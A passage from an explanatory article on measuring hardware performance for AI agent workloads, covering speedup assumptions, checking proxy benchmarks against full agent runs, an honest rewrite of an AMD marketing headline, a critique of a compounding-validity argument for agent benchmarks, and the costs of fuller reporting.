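| 30% | 1 / (0.70 + 0.15) | 1.18 | 8 minutes 30 seconds |

Later improvements help less. After tool speed first doubles, tools take about 18% of the second task's time, so doubling their speed again makes the task only about 1.10 times faster.

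The calculation assumes that:

- **The share comes from the buyer's workload on the old system.** The 90.6% came from a document-search pipeline, so it is a poor choice for a coding agent.
- **All tool time speeds up equally.** If a third of the 30% is waiting for websites, only 20% of the task benefits, and the speedup falls from 1.18 to 1.11.
- **Tools and inference do not overlap.** If the model works while a tool runs, shortening the tool's time may save less than the formula predicts.
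- **The agent takes the same steps on both systems.** A shorter wait might prevent a timeout and so change what the agent does next.
- **$s$ is the speedup of one task.** A throughput ratio, such as those in AMD's suite, may overstate it.

The share $p$ is usually the least certain number, so a report should give a range. The current version of the Georgia Tech and Intel study found shares from 12% to 89%, which means that doubling tool speed makes a task between 1.06 and 1.80 times faster. If a vendor can't say where its customers fall in that range, it should publish only the tool result and let buyers calculate the overall speedup from their own share.

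### Checking a proxy against full runs

A proxy is useful for choosing between systems if it ranks them in the same order as full runs of the agent. To check this, a tester runs the proxy on several processors, then runs live agents on the same processors with a sample of tasks from the target workload. The model server, harness and sandbox limits stay the same. Because an agent's results vary between attempts, the tester needs enough runs on each processor to get a reliable average.

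The full runs must also measure what the proxy is meant to predict. A proxy for one agent's speed needs to be compared with completion times, while a proxy for capacity needs a test with many agents at once and a limit on how long they may wait. In both cases the tester should check the success rate, because finishing failed tasks sooner is not a useful improvement.

In this invented example, one agent works at a time:

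| Processor | Proxy score | Tasks completed per hour (A = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 100 |
| B | 1.30 | 110 |
| C | 1.45 | 107 |
| D | 1.90 | 117 |
| E | 2.60 | 124 |

Five processors make ten pairs. The proxy ranks nine pairs correctly and reverses B and C. A common measure of agreement, Kendall's rank correlation, subtracts the number of reversed pairs $D$ from the number of matching pairs $C$ and divides by the total:

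$$\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2} = \frac{9-1}{10} = 0.8$$

A random ranking of five processors would do at least this well about 4% of the time. With three processors, a random ranking would be perfect one time in six, so a vendor that tests only three has shown very little. The reversal of B and C may not matter, because a 3% gap could easily be due to chance.

A proxy can rank processors correctly but still overstate the differences between them. In the example, processor E scores 2.6 times as high as A on the proxy but completes only 24% more tasks. A buyer could use this proxy to pick the fastest processor, but not to decide whether it is worth twice the price. To support that decision, the tester has to fit a rule that converts proxy scores into task speeds and check it on a processor that wasn't used to fit it.

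The set of processors should include designs from several companies. If core count or clock speed ranks them as well as the proxy does, the proxy adds nothing for this purpose.

Chip designers already work in a similar way. According to SPEC, they estimate scores when a design begins, track them through simulations, and compare them with prototypes and then with finished chips. Before letting an agent attempt a task, Zhong and colleagues reproduced the published result for the existing model and accepted the task only if the two figures matched within a set tolerance. A tester validating a proxy could likewise start by reproducing a known result, to catch a faulty set-up before comparing processors.

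### Rewriting a headline

AMD titled its July results *Agentic AI: AMD EPYC 9005 CPUs Wins Today*. Readers could take this to mean that agents did better work, or finished it sooner, on AMD's processors. An accurate version would be:

> AMD's 192-core EPYC 9965 scored 82% higher than Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P in AMD's tests, which ran software that supports AI agents but did not run any agents.

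A short note could follow:

> AMD chose and ran the tests. The score gives equal weight to five groups of tests, in which the EPYC 9965 led by 49% to 139%. The results do not include the agent's main model and do not show how much sooner an agent would finish a task.

The result is just as large in this version, and a buyer can also see that the processors have different numbers of cores, which the original title omits.

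### Whether measurement errors multiply

In August 2026, Caban argued that the errors in an agent benchmark compound. The argument divides an evaluation into the choice of tasks, the simulation of users and the grading, and gives each a validity between 0 and 1. The validity of the whole is then at most

$$V_{\text{total}} \leq V_1 \times V_2 \times V_3$$

If the stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of what they should measure, the limit is $0.70 \times 0.80 \times 0.75 = 0.42$. An evaluator who looked only at the worst stage would put the limit at 0.70. The general point is sound, since careful grading can't fix a test that has the wrong tasks or an unrealistic customer.

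Putting real numbers into the formula is much harder. Caban estimates 0.62 for τ-bench's tasks and 0.88 for its simulated customers when they stand in for speakers of Standard American English. The second figure falls to 0.80 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. But the 0.62 comes from the airline tasks, where an agent that does nothing passes 38%, while the customer study used the retail tasks. The same agent passes only 6% of the retail tasks, which would give 0.94 instead of 0.62. Multiplied by 0.88 for the simulated customers, that would raise the product of the two stages from 0.55 to 0.83.

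The SWE-bench estimate, 0.59, has a more basic problem: it treats the share of leaderboard entries that changed rank, 41%, as the share of faulty tasks. The 41% is also from SWE-bench Lite, although Caban attributes it to Verified. Yu and colleagues found weak tests in about 5% of Verified tasks, which would give 0.95 by the same method, but the 5% doesn't include the overly strict tests that OpenAI found later.

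Neither benchmark has a total, because $V_3$ measures agreement between graders and both benchmarks grade by a fixed rule. A fixed rule always gives the same answer the same grade, even when that grade is wrong, so agreement statistics can't detect its errors. In Caban's example, the question asks for the capital of France, and a program that searches for the word "Paris" marks "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" as correct.

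The same problem affects the paper's survey of 55 publications, which were chosen to cover different kinds of failure. Of these, 26 reported no agreement statistic corrected for chance. Some of the 26, including the τ-bench and SWE-bench papers, use fixed rules for which the statistic is undefined, so its absence is not a fault. They still need evidence that the rules accept good work and reject bad work.

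Caban presents the formula as a conceptual limit rather than a theorem and acknowledges that it assumes independent errors. If one company's models write the tasks, play the customer and grade the answers, they may share a bias that separate checks miss. Errors can also offset each other in an average score. Multiplying a published score by $V_{\text{total}}$ is therefore not a sound way to correct it. The argument is more useful as a reason to report the evidence for each stage separately and list the stages nobody has checked.

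### What fuller reporting costs

Some of the ten items require almost no extra work. The tester already knows who paid, which parts of the workload the test omits and how much each component counts. SPEC also supplies a program that records much of the system's configuration automatically, and agent harnesses could record model versions, time limits and memory in the same way.

Repeated runs and validation are expensive. Running every task five times costs about five times as much as running it once. To estimate the three validities, Caban recommends that experts review 100 tasks and that real users from at least two groups take part in at least 50, which means 100 or more user sessions if each group attempts all of them. The grader needs a separate comparison with human judgments. A university team may not be able to afford this, and the International Network considers it an open question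 whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice.

Publishing complete records of agents' work can expose customers' data or reveal the answers to a private test. In those cases, a tester can publish summaries and let an outside reviewer inspect the full records under a confidentiality agreement.

The amount of evidence should depend on how people will use the result. SPEC's disclosure rules apply only to public results, so a company comparing two servers for itself doesn't have to follow them. A researcher exploring an idea can reasonably publish a single run and label it as one. A vendor that publishes a figure to influence large purchases should pay for repeated runs and a comparison with live agents, because they cost little compared with the sales it hopes to make.

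Few people read long disclosures, so the most important facts should appear beside the score, with the rest in a linked file. For a partial test, the most important facts are what ran, what the test left out and who ran it.

Testers with little time can still label their results honestly. ServeTheHome, a server review site, ran SPEC CPU 2026 under a publication deadline, and one 192-core machine did not finish in time. The site published the scores it had and told readers to treat them as unofficial estimates. A reviewer with one day to test an agent could likewise publish a first result marked "single run, not validated" and add repeat runs later.
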